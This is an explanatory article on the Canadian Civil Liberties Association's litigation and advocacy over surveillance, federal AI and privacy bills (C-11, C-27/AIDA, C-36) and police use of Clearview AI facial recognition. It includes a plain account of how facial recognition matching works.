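# The Canadian Civil Liberties Association on AI law, facial recognition and surveillance

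## The association, its methods and the law it works with

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) is a national charity, based in Toronto, that defends civil liberties in courts, legislatures and classrooms. It began in 1964 as a response to Bill 99, an Ontario government bill on police powers. The bill would have let the provincial Police Commission detain suspected members of criminal groups without telling their next of kin, deny them a lawyer, and jail them for eight days if they refused to testify, according to *Canadian Civil Liberties Association* on historyofrights.ca. Irving Himel, who led an older group that had come to deal mainly with Ontario, gathered human rights figures in Toronto. They included the writers Pierre Berton and June Callwood and the jurist Bora Laskin, later chief justice of Canada, according to the CCLA's *2020 Annual Report* (2021).

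INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups, lists protecting freedom and dignity "against unreasonable invasion by public authority" among the CCLA's main objectives on its page *Canadian Civil Liberties Association*. That wording fits police forces and ministries better than software vendors, but the association's work on artificial intelligence has had to deal with vendors too.

The CCLA's privacy, technology and surveillance programme does most of its work on AI law, facial recognition and surveillance. Brenda McPhail directed the programme during the first disputes over facial recognition. IT World Canada reported that in January 2021 the CCLA released two studies of the technology and called for a moratorium until Canada had effective legislation. Michael Bryant, a former attorney general of Ontario, became executive director in January 2018 and represented the association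 publicly in its largest technology lawsuit. Daniel Konikoff was the programme's interim director in 2023, when Parliament was studying a federal AI law. Tamir Israel has spoken for the association more recently. The CCLA's website has a July 2026 post under that name objecting to Canada's signing of a global surveillance treaty.

### What each method can achieve

The written brief is the CCLA's cheapest tool. It reaches the people who draft a law or policy, but they are free to ignore it. *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology regarding Bill C-27* (Konikoff, Alford-Duguid and Mendelsohn Aviv, 2023) made 23 recommendations on the federal privacy and AI bill, most of them tied to a numbered clause that a committee member could move to amend. It came with a petition of more than 6,500 signatures, which added no legal argument but gave politicians some idea of how many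 people cared. Police boards also take submissions. When Toronto's board consulted on body-worn cameras in October 2020, the CCLA pressed for rules on use, training and release of footage. According to its annual report, that feedback led to many changes to the policy.

The CCLA uses letters and records requests mainly to get facts, which matters when police adopt a tool without announcing it. It filed access to information requests about police use of Clearview AI, an American face-search company. It has also combined such inquiries with a lawsuit. In spring 2020 Ontario gave police access to a database of residents' COVID-19 test results. The CCLA and several community organisations sued, and the province shut the database down soon afterwards. Data the groups obtained in the settlement showed that police had searched it 95,000 times. The association then sent dozens of letters to police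 services boards, and Ontario's privacy commissioner opened an investigation. This account comes from the CCLA's annual report, but the order of events is fairly strong evidence that pressure produced a result without a judgment.

When the association sues in its own name, it can choose the issue, the evidence and the remedy it seeks. To obtain public interest standing, it must first persuade a court that the case raises a serious issue fit for judges to decide, that it has a genuine interest in the issue, and that the suit is a reasonable and effective way to bring the issue to court. In 2020 the CCLA won such a case against an Ontario law that forced petrol stations to display stickers attacking the federal carbon tax. When it challenged Quebec's ban on religious symbols for some public employees, two levels of court refused to suspend the law before trial.

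More often the association is an intervener, a non-party that a court allows to make arguments in someone else's case. *Affidavit of Noa Mendelsohn Aviv* (2020) puts the total at hundreds of cases, including dozens in the Supreme Court of Canada. An intervener takes the facts as the parties have presented them and cannot settle the case, but it can influence the rule that the court sets for everyone. In *Francis v. Ontario*, a class action over solitary confinement, the province argued that a new statute shielded it from liability. The CCLA argued that it did not, and the Ontario Court of Appeal agreed. The ruling also helps later plaintiffs whose cases have nothing to do with prisons.

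The CCLA also works in coalitions across all of these methods. In 2020, it and five other organisations sued Toronto over crowded homeless shelters. The city settled, promising two metres between beds, and the settlement was binding, unlike a joint letter. When the city fell short, the coalition went back to court and won a ruling that the city had not met its obligations.

### Which law binds whom

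The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution since 1982, binds governments and bodies that act as government. It does not bind private companies, so a shopper has no Charter claim against a shopping centre. Section 8, the right most often at issue in surveillance cases, protects people against unreasonable search or seizure. A court asks first whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy in what the state examined, and then whether a reasonable law authorised the search and officers carried it out reasonably. If the search was unreasonable, a judge in a criminal trial may exclude the evidence.

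Ordinary privacy statutes cover companies and add duties for public bodies. *Weak Privacy, Weak Procurement* (Stevens and Brandusescu, 2021) describes a system divided by jurisdiction (federal or provincial) and sector (public or private). This division also determines how much a privacy commissioner can do about a breach.

| Who is collecting the information | Main statute | What the commissioner can do |
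|---|---|---|
| Federal institutions, including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) | Privacy Act | Investigate and recommend |
| Businesses in most provinces, and personal information that crosses provincial or national borders | PIPEDA, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act | Investigate and recommend; the Federal Court can then make an order |
| Businesses operating within Alberta, British Columbia or Quebec | Each province's own private-sector law | Issue binding orders; Quebec's regulator can also impose penalties |
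| Provincial bodies and municipal police | Each province's public-sector law | Varies by province; Ontario's commissioner can order a body to stop a collection and destroy the records |

Several laws can apply to one search. If a Toronto detective uploads a photograph to a foreign company's website, the Charter and Ontario's public-sector law apply to the police, while PIPEDA applies to the company's commercial handling of Canadians' images. A finding against the company doesn't settle whether the detective broke the law.

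Canadian statutes also barely covered facial recognition as of 2021. Stevens and Brandusescu found no Canadian law that prevented police from using facial patterns to identify people or from buying the software to do it, and none that clearly authorised it. The federal Privacy Act let institutions give personal information to the RCMP on a written request that named a law enforcement purpose and described the information sought. Ontario's equivalent did not require a written request. Only Quebec required both government and business to disclose the creation of a biometric database (one built from bodily measurements).

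### How facial recognition works

Suppose police have a still from a shop's camera showing someone they can't identify. Facial recognition software finds the face, corrects for its angle and size, and converts it into a template, which is a list of numbers that a trained model computes so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. The software compares this template with stored ones, perhaps from a collection of arrest photographs, and gives each pair a similarity score. It returns the highest scorers as a ranked list of candidates, and a human examiner picks one face or rejects them all. A chosen face is only a lead, and its value depends a good deal on whether investigators check it.

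Unlocking a phone uses the same template but is an easier task, because the software compares the face at the screen only with the owner's. Specialists call this verification, or one-to-one matching. Searching a database for an unknown face is called identification, or one-to-many matching, and false matches increase with the size of the database. If the chance of a false match in a single comparison is *f* and the database holds *N* other people, the expected number of false matches is *N* × *f*. If *f* is one in 100,000, a phone will almost never open for a stranger, but a search through a million faces at the same setting will produce about ten false matches.

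An operator can reduce false matches by raising the minimum score the system counts as a match, but it will then miss more true matches. Raising the score doesn't help if the system always returns its best candidates and the person in the picture isn't in the database, because every name on the list is then wrong. The examiner is also only a limited safeguard, because the software has already selected the people who look most like the suspect.

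Error rates also differ between racial groups. Stevens and Brandusescu cite a 2019 test of 189 algorithms that found false identifications 10 to 100 times more likely for Black and East Asian faces, though the best software has improved since then. The gap matters in a search because a tenfold increase in *f* turns ten expected false matches into a hundred.

### The suit against Waterfront Toronto

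The CCLA's case over Quayside, a 12-acre site near downtown Toronto, shows most fully how it litigates over technology. Facial recognition was only one of its concerns. Waterfront Toronto, a corporation that the federal, Ontario and city governments set up to redevelop the lakeshore, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, as its partner for the site in 2017. The two signed a framework agreement that October and a fuller Plan Development Agreement in July 2018. Sidewalk proposed to build sensors, including radar and high-resolution cameras, into streetlights, roads and buildings, and to use the data to model how people behave. Bryant (2019), in *Affidavit of Michael Bryant*, argued that data would be captured constantly from the neighbourhood's expected 5,000 residents and anyone who walked through.

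On 16 April 2019 the CCLA and Lester Brown, a Toronto resident, asked Ontario's Divisional Court to quash both agreements. The CCLA's *Amended Notice of Application to Divisional Court for Judicial Review* names Waterfront Toronto and all three governments as respondents, but not Sidewalk Labs. The Charter gave the applicants no claim against a company, so they challenged the public decisions that allowed the company to take part. They argued that Waterfront Toronto has to respect the Charter because it takes its powers from statute, carries out government policy and operates under routine government control.

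Their first ground was that Waterfront Toronto had no legal authority to set data policy, an argument that did not depend on the Charter. The corporation's founding statute lets it develop land and attract private investment, but the CCLA found nothing in it about setting policy on who collects, owns or uses residents' data. The CCLA also argued that no government had validly delegated that power to the corporation. Ontario's infrastructure minister could delegate certain powers only to a Crown agency, and the statute expressly provides that Waterfront Toronto is not one. If the corporation had no such authority, it could not delegate the drafting of data rules to Sidewalk.

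The second ground relied on four Charter rights. Under section 8, the applicants argued that people on a public street expect strangers to notice them but do not expect mass capture of their movements for a company's profit. Under section 7, which protects life, liberty and security of the person, they pointed to the psychological stress of continuous monitoring. Under sections 2(c) and 2(d), which protect peaceful assembly and association, they argued that location data and facial recognition can reveal whom people meet and for what cause, so some people stay away if they even believe they are being tracked.

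The Charter claim depended on Waterfront Toronto being close to government, but much of Bryant's evidence was about how little government had supervised it. City staff, for instance, had no part in negotiating the 2018 agreement. The two positions are compatible, since a government may control a body in law and neglect it in practice, but a court would have had to address the tension between them.

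The respondents first answered that the association should wait. A spokesman for the mayor told CTV News, in *Canadian Civil Liberties Association files lawsuit over Quayside project*, that Sidewalk's final proposal would get "full public scrutiny". Waterfront Toronto's *Motion Record* (2020) argued that the corporation had approved no plan, that the 2018 agreement did not oblige it to approve one, and that it expected no construction before 2023. The corporation asked the court to strike out the Charter claims as premature and speculative, while letting the question of its statutory authority go to a hearing.

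This was a serious reply to the Charter claims, because Canadian courts want facts before they rule on rights. In 1985 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to cruise missile testing because the feared harm was conjecture. The CCLA's best response was that the wrong had already happened, because governments had a duty to set data rules before the project began and had instead let a vendor draft them. Waterfront Toronto was less convincing when it argued that a privacy breach under PIPEDA requires a failure of security safeguards. The application complained of collection without meaningful consent and for purposes a reasonable person would not consider appropriate, which PIPEDA treats separately from safeguards.

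No judge ruled on any part of the case. The motion was due to be heard on 25 March 2020 but was adjourned on 17 March, according to the CCLA's timeline, when the pandemic limited hearings to urgent matters. On 7 May Sidewalk announced it was abandoning Quayside. The company blamed "unprecedented economic uncertainty", as Deschamps reported in *Sidewalk Labs pulls out of smart city project planned for Toronto waterfront*. Its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, added that the Toronto property market had made the site too hard to finance without giving up core parts of the plan.

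The CCLA claimed a victory. Its statement that day (2020) called the challenge from residents and the courts "a major factor", though its annual report later called it "one factor". In a June 2020 blog post, the association described COVID-19 as an excuse and said openly that the suit was meant to exert pressure that local resistance alone might not. Others also doubted the company's explanation. York University's *Sidewalk Labs Withdraws from Quayside Development Project* (2020) raised the possibility that Alphabet, Google's parent, had used the pandemic to leave a project already in trouble, and the academic account *Sidewalk Labs closed down* emphasized how badly the company had misread Toronto's politics and land-use planning.

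Some of this is plausible, but the dates suggest that the lawsuit deserves little of the credit. In October 2019, six months after the CCLA sued, Waterfront Toronto's board voted unanimously to continue evaluating the project. Sidewalk left six months later, early in the pandemic and before the court had heard the main legal questions. By late June, Waterfront Toronto's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2020) papers described the development agreement as terminated. The court therefore had nothing to quash, and the case did not test how far the Charter applies to a privately run sensor network.

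## The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and the federal privacy bills

When Sidewalk Labs left Toronto in May 2020, there were still no new rules on what companies may do with data about people in public places. That November the federal government proposed some in Bill C-11, which would have replaced PIPEDA, the privacy law for business, with a Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA). The CCLA was cautiously hopeful in *Did we get the privacy law we need*, a quick first reading of the 119-page bill. It highlighted a right to know how AI had made a prediction or decision about a person, order-making powers for the federal privacy commissioner, and penalties of up to 5% of global revenue or $25 million. The association also noted that businesses would not need consent for uses people should reasonably expect, and regretted that the bill did not recognise privacy as a human right.

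Others objected more strongly. Daniel Therrien, then the privacy commissioner, called the bill "a step back overall" because provisions meant to give people more control gave them less, according to CTV News' *Privacy commissioner pans feds planned privacy reforms, says changes needed*. Kenyon (2021), in *Bill C-11 Explained*, described the view of the Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group, that the bill served consumer interests and was not based on human rights principles. The bill never got past second reading and lapsed when that Parliament ended in August 2021, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2020* (2020).

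In June 2022, Bill C-27 revived the CPPA and a tribunal to help enforce it, and added the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Of the 23 recommendations in the CCLA's September 2023 brief, 13 concerned AIDA. Konikoff and colleagues started from the premise that a law should not balance privacy against commercial interests and put the commercial interests first. Their main model was the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal.

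### A shopping mall under AIDA

Suppose a company puts cameras in the directory screens of its malls. Software estimates the age and gender of each passer-by, the company uses the totals to decide which shops to attract, and guards get an alert when several young men gather. The first part of this example resembles a real case in the brief, in which Cadillac Fairview collected five million images of shoppers without their consent.

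AIDA's main duties would have applied only to high-impact systems, which the bill left to later regulations to define. The CCLA asked whether the term meant the systems that do the most harm, affect the most people or serve the most businesses. Under section 7, whoever was responsible for a system would have decided whether it qualified, and they would have had an obvious interest in deciding that it did not. Recommendation 15 called for a definition in the statute, based on a system's potential for material and immaterial harm, and recommendation 18 called for an independent assessor to apply it. The association also wanted tiers like the EU's, which ban some systems, require a formal assessment before others are used, require disclosure for a lower tier and leave the rest alone.

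Even then, the mall's software would probably not have been banned. Konikoff and colleagues listed real-time, remote biometric identification among the uses the EU would prohibit, but the European proposal prohibited it only for law enforcement. Software that guesses someone's age also does not identify them. The more likely result was a formal assessment or a requirement to tell shoppers about the software.

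If the owner accepted the high-impact label, AIDA would have required it to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output, monitor those measures, and publish a plain-language description of the system online, which few shoppers would have found. The CCLA's Recommendation 19 would have extended transparency duties to all AI systems, including an explanation of how a system reached its decisions, what data trained it and how accurate it was. The CCLA also wanted people to have notice and a chance to opt out. A doctor who uses AI can easily offer patients both, but a mall camera has to capture a person's face before it can exclude them, and the brief did not address this problem.

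AIDA defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss to an individual. A shopper scanned by facial recognition without knowing it has usually suffered none of these, so a store owner could easily have concluded that the system posed little risk of harm. The CCLA wanted AIDA's purpose clause to recognise privacy as a fundamental human right (recommendation 11) and its definition of harm to include threats to privacy, dignity and autonomy (recommendation 12). It drew on the law professor Margot Kaminski, who argues that regulation based on measurable risk tends to undervalue injuries that are hard to quantify.

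Privacy statutes protect information about identifiable people, but an AI system can treat someone badly without knowing who they are. The government therefore could not address this harm just by pointing to the CPPA, the privacy legislation in the same bill. Canadian human rights tribunals already award compensation for loss of dignity, even though it is hard to measure.

Recommendation 13 would have included harm to groups as well as to individuals. If the guards follow young men a little more closely than everyone else, the difference may barely show in a single visit but would show in a year of alerts. Sam Andrey of The Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, similarly told the Commons industry committee that harm to individuals can be hard to prove and may appear only across a population (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #94 for Industry, Science and Technology*).

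### Whether bias can ever be justified

The alerts about young men may also count as biased output, which AIDA defined as output that disadvantages someone "without justification" on a ground that human rights law prohibits, such as age or sex. Section 36(a) let cabinet decide by regulation what counted as justification. Konikoff and colleagues found it "difficult to conceive of anything" that could justify biased output, and feared that companies would use pre-approved excuses to hide discrimination. Their recommendations 14 and 16 would have deleted the phrase "without justification" and cabinet's power to define it.

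Canadian human rights law avoids this difficulty. The Canadian Human Rights Act allows an employer or service provider to defend a discriminatory practice as a genuine requirement if accommodating the people affected would cause undue hardship in health, safety or cost. In 1992 the Supreme Court let an Ontario insurer charge young, single men more for car insurance because the statistics supported the difference and the industry had no practical alternative at the time. Software that set the same premiums would have produced biased output under the CCLA's definition, even though the premiums were lawful.

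The association's claim is therefore too broad, but its amendment would have done less damage than the insurance case suggests. AIDA would have required companies to assess and mitigate the risk of biased output from high-impact systems, but it would not have banned such output. An insurer could have kept its premiums if it documented the difference and looked for ways to reduce it.

The objection to section 36(a) is stronger. Under human rights law, the party that discriminates has to prove its defence to a tribunal or court, and decades of decisions limit what it can argue. A cabinet regulation could have provided an easier defence. Parliament could have prevented this by tying "justification" to the defences in human rights statutes. The mall's owner would probably fail that test, since guards can watch for theft without sorting shoppers by age and sex.

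### The regulator and the exemptions

The industry minister, whose department promotes Canadian AI, would have enforced AIDA and could have issued orders to companies. The AI and data commissioner planned under the act would have served at the minister's discretion. Recommendation 17 was to create an independent regulator or have the minister share oversight with the privacy commissioner. In its petition, the CCLA went further and asked for the privacy commissioner to have sole oversight, with more funding. Andrey also told the committee that shoppers could not complain to the AI commissioner themselves, a problem neither document addressed.

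Section 3(2) of AIDA exempted products under the direction or control of the defence minister, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic spy agency. Cabinet could add other departments and agencies. If the mall's vendor sold the same software to the intelligence service, AIDA would not have applied to it there. Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a coalition the CCLA often works with, asked the committee what would happen if someone leaked or stole such a tool, or sold it abroad. Recommendation 20 would have removed the exemption.

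AIDA did not cover police because it regulated commercial activity. A company that built facial recognition for police could have had duties under the act, but the officers using the software would not. The CCLA's recommendations 21 and 22 would have extended the act to public bodies. The CCLA had good reason to want this, since governments buy much of their AI from companies, but these were the hardest of its amendments to make. AIDA relied on the federal power over interprovincial and international trade, which is a weak basis for regulating a city police force. Commons committees also cannot widen a bill beyond the principle that the House approved at second reading. The last recommendation, for annual reports and periodic parliamentary review, faced neither obstacle.

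### Consent, biometrics and automated decisions

The CPPA was at least as relevant to the mall case. Section 18(3) would have let a company collect information without a person's knowledge or consent if the company judged that its "legitimate interest" outweighed any adverse effect on that person. A reasonable person had to expect the collection, and the company could not use the information to influence the person's behaviour and had to record its assessment for the privacy commissioner. Hidden cameras in a directory screen might well have failed the first condition, but someone would have had to discover them and complain first.

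The CCLA wanted to delete section 18(3) (recommendation 8), along with a power to add exceptions by regulation (7) and a similar open-ended permission to use de-identified information (9). John Lawford of the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a consumer group, told the committee that the legitimate-interest exception came from European law without the fundamental right to privacy that limits it there. Lawford wanted Parliament to reject the whole bill and keep PIPEDA. Philippe Dufresne, who had succeeded Therrien as privacy commissioner, disagreed and called the bill "a step in the right direction", as Tech Newsday's *Proposed overhaul of Canada's private sector privacy law* reported.

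The brief is weaker on section 12, which it misreads as a set of exemptions from consent. The section required every collection of personal information to be one a reasonable person would consider appropriate, "whether or not consent is required". The factors to consider included whether the company had a legitimate need and whether the loss of privacy was proportionate to the benefit. Recommendations 4 and 6 would have removed these two factors, although a regulator could have used either against the mall. For example, counting visitors is a legitimate need, but an infrared counter at the door does it without recording faces.

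The CPPA often referred to sensitive information without defining it, and the association's recommendation 3 would have listed biometric data among the sensitive kinds. In November 2023 Konikoff made this one of three priorities before the committee, alongside privacy as a human right and the consent exceptions. The Right2YourFace coalition, a group of organisations and scholars that includes the CCLA and wants stronger limits on facial recognition, held the same position. On 1 November the coalition had issued a release calling the government's legislation on the technology "dangerous", according to a list of posts kept by the CCLA.

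The CCLA said less about automated decisions. It had included the right to an explanation among the highlights of Bill C-11, and Bill C-27 kept a version of that right, but the CCLA made no recommendation about it in its 2023 brief. It requested notice and an opt-out in the brief's section on AIDA. In testimony on openparliament.ca, another witness told the committee that notice mattered for the CPPA too, because people could ask for an explanation, but someone refused a credit card might never learn that software had made the decision.

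### From amendment to withdrawal

François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, defended the use of regulations as a way to keep up with AI. His office said Bill C-27 offered "a flexible framework" for rules that could evolve with the technology. The CCLA answered that legislators and the public have much less chance to examine regulations, and that cabinet can change them easily. But the CCLA also complained in its brief that generative AI had already overtaken a bill barely a year old, which lends some support to the minister's argument. The EU's final act combines the two approaches by listing high-risk uses in the law and letting the European Commission add to the list.

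An open letter from 75 AI experts called for quick passage, and some supporters thought a flawed AI law was better than none. Matthew Hatfield of OpenMedia, a digital rights group, warned the committee that if Canada legislated before larger countries, it could become a "dumping ground" for AI practices banned elsewhere.

On 20 October 2023 Champagne sent the committee draft amendments. One would have described privacy as a fundamental right in the preamble, according to The Hill Times' *Data privacy as a human right must be recognized*, and witnesses understood that the CPPA's own text would also include this description. Konikoff welcomed the change but said the "biggest weak spot" was that it did not extend to AIDA. Champagne had also given the committee a list of proposed high-impact systems, which partly addressed the CCLA's complaint about definitions.

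The association was never firmly committed to saving AIDA. In its brief, it asked for heavy amendment "if Parliament is not going to scrap AIDA entirely". On 25 September 2023, the day before the committee began its study, it joined 45 organisations and experts in a letter asking Champagne to separate AIDA from the privacy bill. The CCLA's *Canadians deserve to be protected from AI overreach* described the letter's specific changes as a bare minimum. These included recognising privacy as a human right, defining terms more clearly, consulting more widely, covering government and ending the industry department's sole control. In November, Konikoff told the committee that AIDA needed "fundamental rethinking" if Parliament did not scrap, reset or separate it.

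The petition called for revisions to AIDA and a moratorium on facial recognition in Canadian industries until a regulatory framework was in place. The House ethics committee had recommended such a moratorium in its study of the technology. By November 2023, the petition had more than 8,000 signatures.

By April 2024 the CCLA no longer supported amending AIDA. It joined a call from 60 organisations, companies and experts for the minister to withdraw the act from Bill C-27 and hold a full public consultation. CCLA (2024) called the act a disaster for privacy and human rights, and the "hasty, confusing and rushed" review a disaster for democracy. OpenMedia said in its announcement that Parliament could not fix the bill.

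This was a change of emphasis more than of principle, and the brief's reasoning had pointed towards it. Konikoff and colleagues had written that so much of AIDA depended on unwritten regulations that there was "hardly any law to amend". Correcting definitions in committee could not make up for the consultation the government had skipped before introducing the act, and the minister's amendments during the study meant that witnesses were commenting on a changing text. Withdrawal carried the risk that the 75 experts wanted to avoid, because nothing obliged the government to introduce a better AI bill.

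### After Bill C-27

AIDA and the privacy reforms died with Bill C-27 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament in January 2025 after announcing plans to resign. The bill had been in committee since April 2023, and the government never withdrew AIDA.

In May 2025, the CCLA, eight other organisations and five experts signed a joint letter explaining the failure of Bill C-27. OpenMedia's *Civil Society Joint Letter* (2025) blamed it largely on the bundling of several reforms into one bill. Many signatories had supported parts of the bill but could not endorse all of it, and each part had to wait for the others. They asked Mark Carney's new government for separate bills, public consultation where none had taken place, and early action on reforms with broad support, such as online privacy. Their account explains fairly well why the bill was still in committee after 20 months, although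 it died because Parliament was prorogued.

Critics also objected to the government's next consultation. In October 2025 it gave the public 30 days to comment on a national AI strategy and appointed a task force that critics considered tilted towards industry. More than 160 organisations and experts protested in an open letter. Civil society groups opened their own People's Consultation on AI on 21 January 2026, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada's 30-day rapid sprint* (2026). The Canadian Civil Liberties Association invited submissions by 15 March, ranging from notes of neighbourhood discussions to expert papers. The organisers then forwarded the submissions to federal officials, who had no obligation to act on them.

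In its strategy, *AI for All*, the government chose targeted legislation over a general AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36*. On 15 June 2026 Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence, introduced Bill C-36, which would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. It calls privacy a fundamental right, covers automated decisions and sets penalties of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue for certain offences, according to Gowling WLG (2026). The government had separated privacy from AI, as the CCLA asked, but had not reintroduced the AI legislation.

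The CCLA replied the next day with *Bill C-36 proposes empty privacy protections, broad exceptions for corporate data exploitation* (2026). It credited the bill with overdue enforcement powers and a transparency measure for algorithmic decisions, but said the deletion right and the protections for children mostly restated existing law. That criticism is partly fair, since PIPEDA already directs companies to destroy information they no longer need, but an express right backed by fines is easier to use. The CCLA also dismissed the recognition of privacy as a fundamental right, its own first request in 2023, as "purely rhetorical", because other provisions would make commercial use of data a consideration throughout the law.

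Several of the association's complaints repeat those about Bill C-27. Tamir Israel said businesses could ignore consent requirements and keep personal data indefinitely if they "superficially de-identified" it. The bill also doesn't cover federal political parties and sets no transparency or oversight rules for police use of data held by companies. Applied to the mall, it has tougher penalties for breaking privacy law but no equivalent of AIDA's duty to assess an AI system for bias.

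Bill C-36 would also weaken the regulator that the CCLA had wanted to strengthen. It would transfer enforcement from the privacy commissioner to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, whose members Cabinet would appoint. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* (2026) points out that the commission would report to Solomon, whose job includes attracting AI investment. The CCLA had objected on much the same grounds to having the industry minister enforce AIDA, and that objection now applies to all federal privacy law for business.

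The bill was still at first reading in early September 2026, according to IFEBP's *Canadian Legislative Scorecard* (2026). Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports that even if the bill passes, it may not take effect until about 2030. Until then, PIPEDA, in force since 2001, continues to govern the mall's cameras.

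## Police facial recognition and Clearview AI

AIDA would not have covered police forces, and the accompanying privacy bills did not specify when an officer may search a database for a face. The CCLA had raised the problem before any of these bills reached Parliament. In May 2019, Michael Bryant wrote a deputation (a statement to a public body) asking for a moratorium on future use of facial recognition. According to the CCLA's *Facial Fingerprinting*, Bryant considered the technology illegal because it amounted to a mass, warrantless search of innocent people without reasonable and probable cause.

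Toronto police had been using facial recognition since 2018. In *Consultation response*, a joint submission by the CCLA and the British group Privacy International, McPhail and Audibert (2021) say it began as a secretive pilot. By the time a journalist noticed a report on it in the police board's minutes, the force had already decided to adopt the system fully.

Bryant's description is accurate in that the software compares the suspect with every face in the database. But a mugshot database holds pictures that police took when they arrested or charged someone, and police search fingerprint records in much the same way without a warrant. The argument is much stronger against a database of people who have never had contact with police, like the one the American company Clearview AI was already building.

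### Nine police services and Clearview AI

Clearview AI copies faces from public websites such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, converts each into a numerical template and stores it indefinitely with a link to the page it came from. A client who uploads a photograph gets back matching pictures and their links, which may reveal the person's name, employer or friends. The database held about three billion images when the *New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, and 30 billion by 2023.

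The CCLA asked police services in writing whether they had considered or used Clearview. The Ontario Provincial Police, Edmonton police and Halifax police replied that they had no matching records, but news reports later revealed that all three had used it. The RCMP and Calgary police asked for more time, and reporters revealed their use while the CCLA was waiting. The association eventually contacted nine services, eight of which had used Clearview. Journalists exposed this use, and the CCLA's letters showed that a formal inquiry could uncover little of it.

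A police force that replied "no records" may have been telling the truth. Clearview offered trial accounts, and an officer who signed up for one might have left no contract or approval for a records clerk to find. That would still be worrying, because it would mean officers could search billions of faces without their force keeping track. McPhail and Audibert report that internal Clearview data listed 41 Canadian entities as users.

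### The findings against the company and the RCMP

The federal, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia privacy commissioners investigated Clearview together, and the company left the Canadian market in July 2020, during the investigation. In February 2021 the commissioners concluded that Clearview had broken privacy law in all four jurisdictions by collecting images of people's faces without consent and for an inappropriate purpose. People had posted their pictures for social reasons, and Clearview's use of them could expose those people, most of whom would never have any connection to a crime, to investigation, misidentification or a data breach.

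The commissioners recommended that Clearview stop serving Canadian clients, stop collecting facial data from people in Canada and delete what it had. Clearview confirmed that it had stopped serving clients in Canada, but called the other two recommendations unjustified and impossible to carry out.

In June 2021 the federal commissioner found that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act by acquiring and using Clearview. The RCMP disputed this, arguing that section 4 of the act, which limits what personal information a federal institution may collect, did not require it to check whether a vendor had obtained its data lawfully, and that such a duty would be unreasonable. The argument has some practical merit, because a police force cannot audit every supplier. But Clearview's whole product was a collection of other people's photographs, so the RCMP had an obvious reason to ask how the company got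 them before using it.

The RCMP had also kept poor track of its searches. According to CCLA (2021), it reported using Clearview 78 times, but the company's records showed 521 searches. The RCMP agreed to follow the commissioner's recommendations, which included better legal checks and stronger oversight when it acquires new data-driven tools.

In December 2021, the three provincial regulators issued binding orders against Clearview, which the federal commissioner had no power to do. British Columbia's order prohibited Clearview from offering its service in the province and required it to make "best efforts" to stop collecting facial images of people there without their consent and to delete those it already had.

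### Clearview's court challenges

Clearview challenged all three provincial orders in court. It lost in British Columbia's Supreme Court in December 2024 and in the province's Court of Appeal on 18 February 2026, where Iyer (2026) wrote for a unanimous three-judge panel in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. The CCLA welcomed the orders, but it is not listed among the parties or counsel in the appeal, which Clearview brought against the province's commissioner and attorney general.

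Clearview argued first that a provincial law could not bind an American company that no longer did business in the province. Because its software collects faces without regard to location, the company described any collection from British Columbia as incidental. Iyer concluded instead that access to the province was essential, because Clearview's business depends on collecting faces from everywhere and the company said it could not exclude British Columbia. If Clearview were right, any company that gathered personal information through a global search engine would escape domestic privacy law.

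The company also argued that it needed no consent because the photographs were public. The province's rules exempt information in a publication available to the public, "including a magazine, book or newspaper". Iyer found it reasonable to exclude social media from this list because its users, unlike a newspaper's readers, create most of the content. In early 2020, the CCLA had argued instead that people who post a public photograph are not agreeing to every possible use of it, and that most reputable platforms prohibit wholesale copying for commercial purposes. Google, Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and LinkedIn had all sent Clearview cease-and-desist letters.

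Last, Clearview argued that "best efforts" was too vague to enforce. But in an Illinois lawsuit, it had agreed to take steps to stop collecting residents' faces and to block searches of the ones it already had. It told the British Columbia commissioner that it could not do the same there, and did not say why. The court thought it reasonable to make the company work out with the commissioner what it could do.

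On consent and purpose, the judges asked only whether the commissioner's reading of the law was reasonable, not whether it was the best one. On 20 April 2026, Clearview applied to the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal. The docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) shows that the company filed its final reply on 1 June, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the application since.

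On 8 May 2025, Alberta's Court of King's Bench dismissed Clearview's application to quash the province's order, according to Mondaq's *Clearview in the Alberta courts*. But the court also held that the narrow definition of "publicly available" information in Alberta's privacy law violated freedom of expression under section 2(b) of the Charter, as Ahmad, Cassell and Walker (2025) explain in *Alberta Court Finds Sections of Privacy Law Unconstitutional*. Law professor Teresa Scassa called the result a partial victory for the commissioner in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*.

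The constitutional problem extends beyond Clearview because a consent rule strict enough to stop it could also restrict ordinary search engines, which index names and pictures without asking for consent. The requirement of a reasonable purpose distinguishes the two better because it depends on what a company does with the information. The British Columbia court avoided the constitutional issue by finding that the Charter could help interpret the province's rules only if they were ambiguous, and that the commissioner had reasonably treated them as clear.

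*Judicial Reviews* (2021, since updated), a page from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, lists an appeal for 9 October 2026. No result appears to have been published by early December.

### A moratorium on searches and a ban on mass surveillance

The orders against Clearview did not affect police systems that use mugshots, or vendors that obtained pictures lawfully. The CCLA's main proposal therefore covered all police use of facial recognition. McPhail and Audibert asked for a moratorium until legislation provided a clear legal framework, rigorous accountability and transparency, independent oversight and effective enforcement. They pointed out that Canada already has a statute on police use of DNA. They also recommended that the moratorium last until an independent body, including police and civilians, had considered which uses to allow and proposed a national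 policy.

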